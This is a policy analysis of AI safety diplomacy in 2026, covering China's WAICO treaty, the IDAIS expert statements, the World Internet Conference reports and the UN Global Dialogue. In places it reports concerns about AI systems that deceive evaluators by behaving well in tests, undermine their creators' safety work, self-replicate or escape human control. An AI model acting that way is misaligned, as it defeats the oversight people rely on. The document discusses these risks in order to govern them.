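The development half of the plan has visible projects behind it, but most of the safety half does not. China is not solely to blame for this. Mutual recognition needs a partner, and Yao argues that Western governments were themselves moving away from safety, citing the agendas of the Paris and New Delhi summits and the renaming of the British and American safety institutes.

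### What Xi and the conference chair said about control in 2026

Xi mentioned AI "loss of control" in his speech of 17 July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati notes that in January, at a study session of the party's leadership, he had raised the same worry about future technologies in general. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to favour a wider idea of human control, covering people's judgement, agency and power in a world full of AI.

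The two ideas lead to different rules. A requirement that a doctor make the final diagnosis protects human judgement, but it would not stop a model from copying itself to another company's servers. A developer that followed the essay could do a lot of work on "control" without ever testing for deception or self-replication.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group put more weight on the change in emphasis. Xi had spoken about AI safety at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier, and in Shanghai he called for an early warning system. She thinks Chinese models have come close to the frontier, so China's leaders want to show foreign audiences that they have the same concerns. She left open whether this was strategic or opportunistic, and whether action would follow.

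The conference's chair also issued a statement on the opening day, 17 July. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) reproduces it in full. The chair issued it on their own authority, so the governments and companies present did not have to sign it or negotiate every line. Four of its fifteen points deal mainly with safety.

| Point | What it asks for | Whom it addresses |
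|---|---|---|
| 7 | Laws, risk monitoring and emergency response; prevention of abuse; AI that "always remains under human control" | Governments, by implication |
| 8 | Prudent research, "necessary guardrails" on large language models and safe deployment, because of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport | "Global leading AI enterprises" |
| 9 | Defined decision-making authority and behavioural boundaries for AI agents, with tracing and alerts | Not stated |
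| 10 | Joint action against terrorists and organised criminals who use AI, with global crisis mechanisms | Governments, by implication |

The English text does not use the phrase "loss of control". Point 9 comes closest to the problem in practice, because an agent without clear limits might act outside its operators' wishes. Points 8 and 10 are about cyberattacks and malicious users, on which Graylin expected Chinese officials to be most cooperative.

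Point 8 is the only one directed at companies. It applies equally to OpenAI and DeepSeek, since both would count as leading enterprises. But it does not specify which guardrails are necessary or who decides, and no company can be in breach of it because none has agreed to it.

#### Whether any company made a pledge

The only signed outcome in the Chair's Statement is the treaty founding the new organisation, but the statement dates from the opening day, so it could not include anything companies signed later. DigiChina's specialists, who covered the speech, two government initiatives and Moonshot's model launch, do not mention a company pledge either. A small pledge at a side event might have gone unnoticed, but there seems to have been no successor to the 2025 release and no public renewal of the existing commitments.

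There is no evidence that anyone asked the companies to sign, so this was not a refusal and doesn't count directly against the strong claim that Chinese firms would accept demanding commitments at home. It does show that a favorable venue produces commitments only if the convener wants them, and in 2026 the Chinese government apparently wanted to use the conference for other purposes.

One possible reason is that Beijing prefers legal rules to voluntary pledges. Xi called for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency response, and Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects this to mean more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. If the government can order companies to run tests, it has less need for them to pledge to do so. But this preference could also make a future pledge easier to sign, since companies would be promising what the law was about to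 require.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at the 2025 conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Shanghai was then only its tentative seat, and there was no timetable. Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement on China's behalf. It gives the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a permanent seat in Shanghai and describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

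#### How many members it has

Published counts of signatories differ because countries kept signing. Twenty-nine governments signed on the first day. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July in the presence of a Chinese assistant foreign minister, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European readers, also lists Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), for a total of 37. By November the Chinese government counted 38.

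These countries are signatories, and under the treaty each becomes a full member only when it ratifies. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Beijing Daily carried the Chinese legislature's decision to ratify on 6 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 to ratify. Russia's government then accepted the agreement by decree. The Russian business site Klerk says the treaty takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the decree, so it may have confused the two. Without a confirmed third ratification, it is uncertain whether WAICO legally existed at the end of November.

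#### What it is for

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets four purposes: AI that serves people and is available to all, a fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, a narrower gap between countries, and joint work on risks. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

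1. matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it;
2. building countries' capacity to use AI;
3. aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
4. cooperating in science and on open-source software;
5. promoting global governance and convergence with the UN process;
6. cooperating with other international organisations.

The purposes include safety, but none of the six functions is specifically about testing models or supervising developers. Safety work would have to take the form of a common rule or standard under the third function.

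#### Who decides

WAICO has two organs, a Council of member states and a Secretariat that carries out its decisions. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present to meet. It decides by consensus or, if every effort to reach consensus fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Magliveras describes no veto and no extra votes for large contributors, so on paper China's vote counts the same as Lesotho's.

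If all 38 signatories joined, a quorum would be 26 members, and 18 votes could pass a decision at a meeting of that size. With full attendance, a decision would need 26 votes, so 13 members could block it. Magliveras makes a similar calculation for the original 29 and gets 13 votes, but two-thirds of a 20-member quorum, rounded up, is 14.

He is more worried about the early stage. With only three members, two would make a quorum, and he thinks one vote in favour could then carry a decision. That is true only if the other member abstains, since one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. His underlying concern is still reasonable, because a few early members could adopt the procedural and financial rules before most signatories have ratified.

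China proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters, keeps the official text of the treaty and was the first to ratify it. These roles give China more influence than its votes do. Magliveras calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has so far carried out, although Ma Zhaoxu's 2025 invitation suggests that other governments had some chance to comment on the design.

#### What companies can do in it

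Days after Li's proposal, CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, published a commentary crediting WAICO with "corporate voting rights". According to Magliveras, however, the signed agreement allows only states to join and only their representatives to vote.

Article 9 allows WAICO to accept contributions from corporations and individuals if the Council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO may also earn revenue from cooperative projects. SESEC reports that the Council can grant observer status, but only to states and intergovernmental organisations. The Council can also set up working groups, which companies might be able to join.

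Alibaba or Microsoft could therefore help fund WAICO but could not sign its treaty, vote in its Council or sit there as an observer. A safety commitment by developers would need a separate document, which WAICO could host or promote. Alternatively, the Council could adopt guidelines and leave governments to apply them. Chinese firms would then face them as domestic regulation, and American firms would face them only where they sell to member countries.

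### A rival to existing bodies or a complement to them

Graylin describes two interpretations of WAICO that were circulating at the 2026 conference. One is that WAICO is a rival to the UN, and that China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. The other is that WAICO complements the UN, because it will mainly provide training, computing power and data to developing countries, which the UN also wants to do.

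Several facts support the rival reading. Schaefer calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which works with the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Ma Zhaoxu said in 2025 that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Magliveras thinks UN negotiators could hardly ignore any binding principles WAICO produced, since the UN has no AI treaty under discussion.

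Supporters of the complementary reading can point out that the agreement refers to the UN several times and that most of its functions concern access and cooperation. SESEC lists capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN as the three priorities, so the guidelines Ma wanted to start with no longer lead the agenda. Xi's offers at the conference were also practical. Caixin Global (2026) reported 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with regional blocs, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Guterres meanwhile proposed a UN fund for skills, data and affordable computing.

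Guterres's attendance is weaker evidence of endorsement than Chinese coverage implies. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance initiative. That describes the organisation's origin and does not endorse it as a rule-maker. In the same speech he said that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI. He also wanted mutually recognised model-testing standards grounded in international law.

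The text alone can't settle whether the organization will make rules, because one of its six functions would be enough if the Council chose to use it, which takes a two-thirds vote. The membership is better evidence. The Business Times' *Waico* pointed out that no G7 or EU country had signed. SESEC's list of 37 countries also includes none of the home countries of the non-Chinese companies that signed at Seoul, which are the United States, Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. India, Singapore and Thailand are missing too, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference.

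Among developers near the frontier, WAICO's members therefore have direct authority only over the Chinese ones, which Beijing can already regulate by itself. WAICO is so far an incomplete rival to the bodies that Western developers answer to.

WAICO could matter more as a group of customers. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that its members cover nearly half the world's territory and population, though the population figure looks high because India is not a member. If Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam all required a test to WAICO's standard before a government office could buy a model, OpenAI and Google would have to take that standard into account. The Business Times similarly argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority.

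Graylin concludes that the rival reading is right about China's intent and the complementary reading is right about the substance, which seems a fair summary of the first months. Members don't have to choose one forum over another. Klerk notes that Russia also promotes its approach through the UN Dialogue, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which is the kind of parallel membership that Alter and Raustiala describe.

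### What a Shanghai seat gains and costs

The main advantage of meeting in China is that Chinese participation is easy to secure, because the host government's invitation already implies its consent and executives do not need permission to leave the country.

There may also be a commercial gain, since Graylin reports that a growing share of Chinese developers' revenue comes from abroad. Malaysia, a founding signatory of WAICO, is one example. Yao describes a Malaysian company that runs DeepSeek's open models on Chinese chips, and a national laboratory that has adapted Z.ai's models for the country's own platform. A Malaysian ministry could ask Z.ai for the safety framework it promised at Seoul and never published. No government is known to have done this, but a customer has leverage that the British government, which only kept a list, did not have.

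Western developers may stay away. The CGTN commentary itself mentions that the US State Department had warned of the export of "techno-authoritarian governance". An American chief executive who signed a WAICO-sponsored text would have to explain it to people who take that warning seriously. If American companies stayed out, the Chinese signatories would expect to lose more to rivals. Graylin found that his Chinese contacts already doubted whether the United States would honour an agreement.

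The conference attracts individuals much more easily than companies. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt all spoke in 2025, but none of them could commit a company to anything. Scientists also held a separate safety dialogue in Shanghai that year.

A Shanghai text could also end up covering something other than AI safety, given how Chinese regulators understand *anquan*. Sceptics of engagement worry that joint work would legitimise Chinese rules on content. China's politics could also limit WAICO's membership. The organization is open to all states, but Costigan doubts that Beijing would support Taiwan's effort to build its own language model, whatever its documents say about respecting diversity.

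Graylin recommends that Western governments engage anyway, through observer status, technical work on evaluation standards and links between WAICO's programmes and the proposed UN fund. However, the most concrete multilateral opening he found in Shanghai was an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Several people he spoke to supported the idea unprompted, and they had the United Nations in mind as a possible host.

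## Expert statements with Chinese and Western co-chairs

The people in Shanghai who told Graylin they would support an international evaluation standard were speaking for themselves. Scientists, former officials and a few company executives have publicly taken similar positions since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. The meetings have moved between Britain, China and Italy with much the same core group, so they come closer than the company pledges to changing the venue while keeping the same participants. But participants sign as individuals, and their statements bind nobody.

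### Five meetings of one group

Two Chinese and two Western scientists founded the series. The Chinese founders are Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, both at Tsinghua University. The Western founders are Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a web page from the research organisation FAR.AI.

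The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which lists the signatories of the first four statements and their employers.

| Meeting | Main demands | Company people from China who signed | Other signatories based in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | None | 4 |
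| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing AI with certain dangerous abilities | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI), Tian Suning (AsiaInfo) | 9 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, money for verification research | Tang Jie (Zhipu) | 10 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines, research on safe design | Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Tian Tian (RealAI) | 13 |
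| London, April 2026 | Defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Unclear | Unclear |

The core group of Chinese signatories has been stable. Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed at Ditchley Park. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua joined them in Beijing and have signed at least twice since. The lists differ on one name, Ya-Qin Zhang, whom FAR.AI's page includes among the Venice signatories and the IDAIS list does not.

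The group first met just before the Bletchley summit. In *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from Russell's research centre, CHAI, Bengio called on developers to show that their approach was safe before training or deploying a system.

The Beijing demands were much more specific. The signatories wanted a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The ban would also cover systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. On the second day they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers said the officials were enthusiastic.

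In Venice the group turned to enforcement. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a version of the Venice text published in Noema, proposes that developers demonstrate to their own country's authorities that a system will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. States could make market access conditional on compliance with global standards, so a developer that failed to comply could lose foreign customers.

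The London signatories focused on malicious use. In their statement, which Tsinghua AIR reproduces in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they warned that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted developers to give vetted defenders early access to new models and to verify the identity of users of the most capable ones. For openly released models, they recommended removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

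### Whether company people signed more readily in China

On the first four lists, people from Chinese companies accounted for 6 of the 28 China-based signatures at the Beijing and Shanghai meetings (21%) and 1 of the 15 at the Ditchley Park and Venice meetings (7%). The direction of this difference fits the claim about forums, but if company people had been equally likely to appear on the lists from China and Europe, a split at least this uneven would still come up about one time in five. The uncertainty is larger than that figure suggests because several people signed more than once.

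Travel could explain most of the difference. An executive in Beijing can attend a two-day meeting at a local hotel far more easily than a four-day one in Venice, whatever he thinks of the host. The lists also include only people who came and agreed. The organisers have not published whom they invited, so few company people may have attended in Venice because few were invited.

The gap nearly disappears among the eight main developers. Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing and its chief scientist signed in Venice six months later, so its leaders did not need a Chinese venue to sign. StepFun's co-founder signed in Shanghai. The other company signatures in China came from ByteDance, the AI security firm RealAI, and Tian Suning, a telecoms and software investor.

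The Beijing text was the strictest of the first three and drew the most signatures from company employees. This doesn't support the strong claim, that a Chinese venue can win acceptance even for demanding terms, because signing as an individual is no harder when the text asks for a ban on self-replicating systems than when it asks for more research. The burden of complying falls on the employer, and only if the employer later accepts the duty.

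People from Western AI companies also signed at a Chinese venue. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in both Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, signed in Shanghai. Chinese and Western individuals are evidently willing to sign this kind of statement at each other's venues.

### The Shanghai Consensus

The fourth IDAIS meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, ending the day before the World AI Conference opened. The Safe AI Forum held it with Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. It focused on deception, such as a model behaving well in tests but differently once in use. Concordia AI noted that earlier statements had treated such dangers as mostly in the future. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

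They made three demands:

1. **Safety assurance from developers.** Authorities should require rigorous evaluations and red-teaming of advanced models, with monitoring before and after release.
2. **Global verifiable red lines.** Governments should agree on actions that AI must never take, and an international body should coordinate the standards and the checking. "Verifiable" means that outsiders can tell whether a system has crossed the line.
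3. **Safe-by-design research.** Developers and funders should work on systems that are safe from the start instead of adding protections to a finished model.

The second demand goes well beyond the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds and do its own checking. No Chinese or Western developer has signed anything like it.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent participant but is not on the published list, which includes two of his researchers. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed as an individual with his company's name beside his own. StepFun has signed neither the Seoul text nor the Chinese industry pledge, so Zhu's signature may be the closest anyone there has come to a public safety commitment, though it did not bind the company.

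Wei Kai and Hu Naying are less famous but matter more for company commitments. Both work at CAICT, the think tank that drafted the Chinese industry pledge. In the alliance that published the pledge, Wei chairs the general working group and Hu chairs a governance group in the security committee.

The scientists then presented the text to senior officials and technology executives. Before the conference, a group including Hinton and Yao also met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining. Such access depends on who holds the office, and the anti-corruption watchdog opened an investigation into Chen sixteen months later.

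### The World Internet Conference reports

The World Internet Conference (WIC) is a Chinese-run body best known for its annual gathering in Wuzhen. Zeng Yi leads its AI safety programme jointly with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who also signed the Shanghai Consensus. Despite the shared leadership, the writing groups for the programme's two reports came entirely from Chinese institutions and the WIC itself.

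The first report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025), proposes a global system centred on the United Nations, with widely accepted standards as early as possible. The system would address misuse and major global risks, give all countries equal opportunities to develop and use AI, represent poorer countries in its decisions, and define the responsibilities of governments, companies and others. The report also criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that may weaken the countries that impose them, a passage that would make it hard for an American developer to endorse.

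A year later, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, concentrated on practical cooperation. They recommended joint action in five areas:

- **Evaluation.** Countries would coordinate safety tests so that others can compare and review the results.
- **Verification.** Outsiders could check safety commitments and follow over time whether developers keep them.
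- **Incidents.** Platforms and countries would report failures to one another and respond jointly.
- **Agents and open models.** Shared arrangements would help trace who is responsible when something goes wrong.
- **Capacity building.** More countries would get usable testing tools, methods and case studies.

For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, such as loss of control, deception and self-replication, the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance. It also recommends that operators keep the option of rolling a system back or shutting it down. These recommendations are close to the Seoul approach and go much further than the Chinese industry pledge. The verification proposal would fill a gap in both pledges. The report describes the conditions that could trigger these risks as still poorly understood and calls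 for forward-looking assessment, but it treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing for now.

In 2025, contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax, Lenovo, ZTE, Weibo and the three state telecoms operators, among other Chinese companies. Staff from Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, 360 and Qi An-Xin joined them in 2026. Of the eight main Chinese developers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax are listed, but Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun are not. All four listed had already signed the domestic pledge, so the programme has not visibly reached developers that the industry alliance could not. No Western frontier developer appears in either year's list.

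A contributor may have supplied a chapter or a single comment, and Zeng and colleagues state that the 2026 report does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country. Alibaba's credit therefore shows that its staff were willing to work on a text that includes thresholds, but it shows very little about whether Alibaba would accept a threshold.

### A closed-door dialogue and a public call

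On 18 July 2026, the day after Xi's speech, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening dialogue at the World AI Conference on frontier safety and critical infrastructure. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), more than 70 people attended, including participants from companies, conference delegations from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao opened by describing the dangers of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking. Other speakers presented work on safety benchmarks and on a model for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is.

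The open discussion covered evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards and the role of safety institutes. The organisers' account names the speakers but does not attribute any remarks in the discussion to individuals, and it mentions no agreed text. A company engineer could have said that a threshold was workable without being quoted to a regulator or a competitor.

By contrast, the Call for AI Red Lines of 2025 drew its force from public names. Xiaomeng Lu writes in DigiChina's collection that more than 200 people, including prominent AI researchers and former heads of state, urged the United Nations to set binding thresholds. Lu does not say which of them were Chinese. She mentions the Call to help explain why Beijing now talks more about safety, and a company can benefit from that official language without signing anything.

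### Why these formats cost less face

Joint leadership removes the impression that one side has written terms for the other, so signatories don't have to explain at home why they accepted a rival's document. A Chinese executive who signs an IDAIS statement can point to Yao and Zhang, who helped convene the dialogue, and can read the text in Chinese. An American can point to Bengio and Russell.

When people sign as individuals, their companies risk less of their own standing. If officials in Beijing disliked the Shanghai Consensus, StepFun could truthfully say that it had signed nothing. The separation is incomplete, since the list prints the company's name and a founder is hard to separate from the company.

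Unattributed discussion further reduces the risk of losing face. Face in Goffman's sense depends on what other people see, so a speaker loses little by making a concession that nobody can publicly attribute to them. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and several university centres held a workshop on crisis coordination under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. People from industry also took part.

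These formats also remove nearly all the other drawbacks of a pledge. Participants take on no compliance duties, and rivals can't gain by breaking a promise because nobody has made one. So the popularity of these formats doesn't show that fear of losing face was what kept companies from making pledges. It could equally be explained by executives who don't mind foreign forums and simply prefer texts that require nothing of them.

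### Whether companies later adopt the wording

These statements do not bind any company. A defender can argue that experts prepare wording that officials and companies take up when they are ready, and that a phrase with Chinese and Western authors is easier for both sides to adopt. Evidence for this would have to be a phrase or idea that appears in an expert text, later appears in a company commitment, and has no more likely source.

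The thresholds that Zhipu promised to set at Seoul in May 2024 resemble the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, which are a much more likely source than the Beijing red lines. Zhipu still has the closest apparent link between the red lines and a company commitment, because its Zhang Peng signed them in March 2024, two months before the company made its promise.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework is the closest match in content, covering nearly all the dangers listed in the Beijing statement. A researcher from the laboratory had also signed the Venice statement. Western frameworks cover many of the same dangers, so the dialogues may not have been the only influence. No company is known to have adopted the laboratory's framework.

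The Chinese industry pledge is the hardest case for the reply. The revised commitments that CAICT presented on 26 July 2025 still contained no verifiable red lines, although Wei and Hu had called for them at the Shanghai dialogue the day before. A day was too short for that call to affect the text, but the IDAIS proposals had been public since March 2024, and Wei and Hu presumably knew them. The only clear echo is a new promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety. Six months later CAICT advised developers to set criteria for acceptable frontier risk, though its example was OpenAI's rule.

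Official language has changed more, but the causes are less certain. Xi spoke of loss of control in 2026, after three years of IDAIS warnings, but he could have heard the same from Chinese advisers. Zheng Nanning, a senior scientist, briefed the party's leadership in April 2025 and warned in July that self-improving AI could exceed human control. The idea of an international body is older than the dialogues, since in October 2023 the Chinese government supported UN discussions on an institution to govern AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In 2026 the chair of the Shanghai conference warned about threats to critical infrastructure three months after the London signatories did, but both were probably reacting to the same improvement in models' hacking ability.

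Terms can also change meaning between expert statements and political speeches. In Venice, the scientists called AI *safety* a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits when dangerous systems stay under control. Ten months later in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang said that AI itself should be an international public good. He was referring to access for developing countries, so a company could repeat his version without doing any safety testing.

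The best-documented borrowing of wording was from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents into a text that governments sponsored at Seoul, not from expert statements into company commitments. Expert wording may still reach companies, since the 2026 WIC report is too recent to judge and regulators can write its thresholds into rules without asking anyone to sign. The scientists seem less willing to wait for companies to volunteer. In London they asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

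## United Nations venues, Geneva and Singapore

The London signatories wanted thresholds in a legal compact, which only governments can conclude. China's government has long preferred to discuss such matters at the United Nations (UN), so the UN is the obvious alternative for anyone who doubts that Chinese companies will sign in London or Washington. But companies cannot join the UN, and the forums it has set up for AI since 2025 mostly collect views and evidence, so a Chinese developer would have struggled to find a safety commitment to sign in Geneva in July 2026.

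### Why Beijing prefers the UN

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, so the United States has no formal advantage there. Most members are developing countries, and China is close to their largest bloc, the Group of 77, which has more than 130 members and often speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". Beijing can therefore usually rely on a sympathetic majority. Because the Assembly has adopted its main AI resolutions by consensus, Beijing can also often have a clause it dislikes removed before the text is final. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries, with American support.

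China has also won support elsewhere for the UN's role. Yao notes that the leaders of BRICS and of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation have declared that the UN should remain central. No member of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, belongs to either.

The G7 offers Chinese companies much less. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, reports that France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI to the G7 summit in June 2026. The briefing names no Chinese developer among the guests.

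Beijing's preference for the UN makes signing under UN auspices less politically risky, since Chinese officials are unlikely to describe the UN as a rival's forum. Chinese companies may still sign elsewhere. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined a list that Britain keeps, and China's government has signed declarations at summits in Britain, France and India.

Beijing may favor the UN without wanting companies to make promises there. Equal votes and consensus protect governments, and companies have no vote. A government may even like a slow forum, because a rule that needs the agreement of 193 states is unlikely to restrict its companies soon.

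### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than two weeks before the Shanghai conference. According to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, the Dialogue is for exchanging good practices, sharing national experience and building common approaches. Its output is a summary by its two co-chairs, so governments do not have to agree on the wording or sign anything.

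The co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice as an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. The shift is only partial, since Estonia belongs to NATO and the European Union.

Attendance counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

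#### What governments and others ranked first

Before the session, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that only governments ranked capacity building, which means helping countries train people, obtain computing power and use AI, as their first priority. Most other groups ranked safety first, including the private sector, according to the trade press article *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (Compare the Cloud, 2026).

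This counts against the idea that the UN is the best place for safety commitments, because the group that decides its agenda was the one that did not put safety first. China's position is close to that of most governments. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on bridging AI divides (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"*, 2026).

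The ranking doesn't show that governments consider safety unimportant. A country with no large developer has more to gain from training and computing power than from a threshold that only American and Chinese models are likely to reach. The submissions were also voluntary, and it is unclear how many Chinese developers contributed. The private sector's preference for safety is therefore weak evidence of whether DeepSeek or Moonshot would sign any commitment.

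It suggests one difference from the nuclear test ban, when non-Western criticism helped push China towards signing. If non-Western governments now care more about access than thresholds, a Chinese developer that publishes no safety framework will face little criticism from them in a UN forum.

#### One more session

The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for it. The Dialogue has no mandate for a third session. Participants in a closed discussion at Brookings on 23 July noted that the scientific panel has a three-year mandate. Some described the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

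Governments agreed to hold the Dialogue in September 2024 and first met in July 2026, about 21 months later. The panel estimates that the size of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. If that rate held throughout, the size of those tasks grew between 8 and 40 times before the first meeting.

### The Independent International Scientific Panel

The panel advises the Dialogue but does not negotiate. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. According to Tanner and colleagues, its preliminary report found that reliable methods for controlling AI agents were lagging behind what the agents can do. It also described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may not get it until too late. The co-chairs made no policy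 recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work.

That restraint could make the findings easier for Chinese companies to use. A company that based a threshold on the panel's evidence would lose less face because it would not appear to be copying Anthropic or OpenAI, and American companies could cite the same evidence. Someone other than the panel would still have to turn the evidence into a threshold and ask developers to accept it.

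The panel attributes about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and about 15% to China. Even if a UN threshold based on training computation applied equally to all countries, it would probably burden mostly American developers, who would have a material reason to object.

The panel's next annual report will inform the New York session. Before then, the panel plans shorter briefs, including one on how well different governance instruments work. That brief could be useful here if it covers voluntary company commitments, most of which have had little outside assessment.

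### What the United States said in Geneva

The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. According to an attendee's notes published by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), she said AI was creating a transformative new industry with significant benefits if people adopted it widely and responsibly.

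This was milder than what the head of her office, Michael Kratsios, had said at the New Delhi summit in February. According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and blamed "bureaucracies and centralised control" for holding back adoption. The United States still signed the New Delhi declaration, along with 85 other countries. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI. Washington evidently did not object to a broad international text that required nothing of it.

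Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported a similar position from a State Department official in June. That leaves some common ground, since Graylin expected Chinese counterparts to cooperate on malicious use, and criminals using AI to attack a hospital would clearly cause real-world harm. But police and cybersecurity agencies would handle a joint response to such attacks, and companies would not necessarily have to promise anything about their models.

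American opposition also affects the companies' choices, because an American developer that signed a UN safety standard would be accepting a kind of rule that its own government says should not exist. A neutral forum could therefore lower political risk for Alibaba but raise it for OpenAI, which might stay away just as it might avoid a forum in Shanghai.

### What companies have promised in UN venues

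The UN can accept promises from companies. Thousands, including Chinese ones, have joined the UN Global Compact since 2000. They commit to principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, report on their progress, and can be expelled if they stop reporting. Nobody has set up an equivalent for frontier AI, but the Compact shows that the obstacle is not legal.

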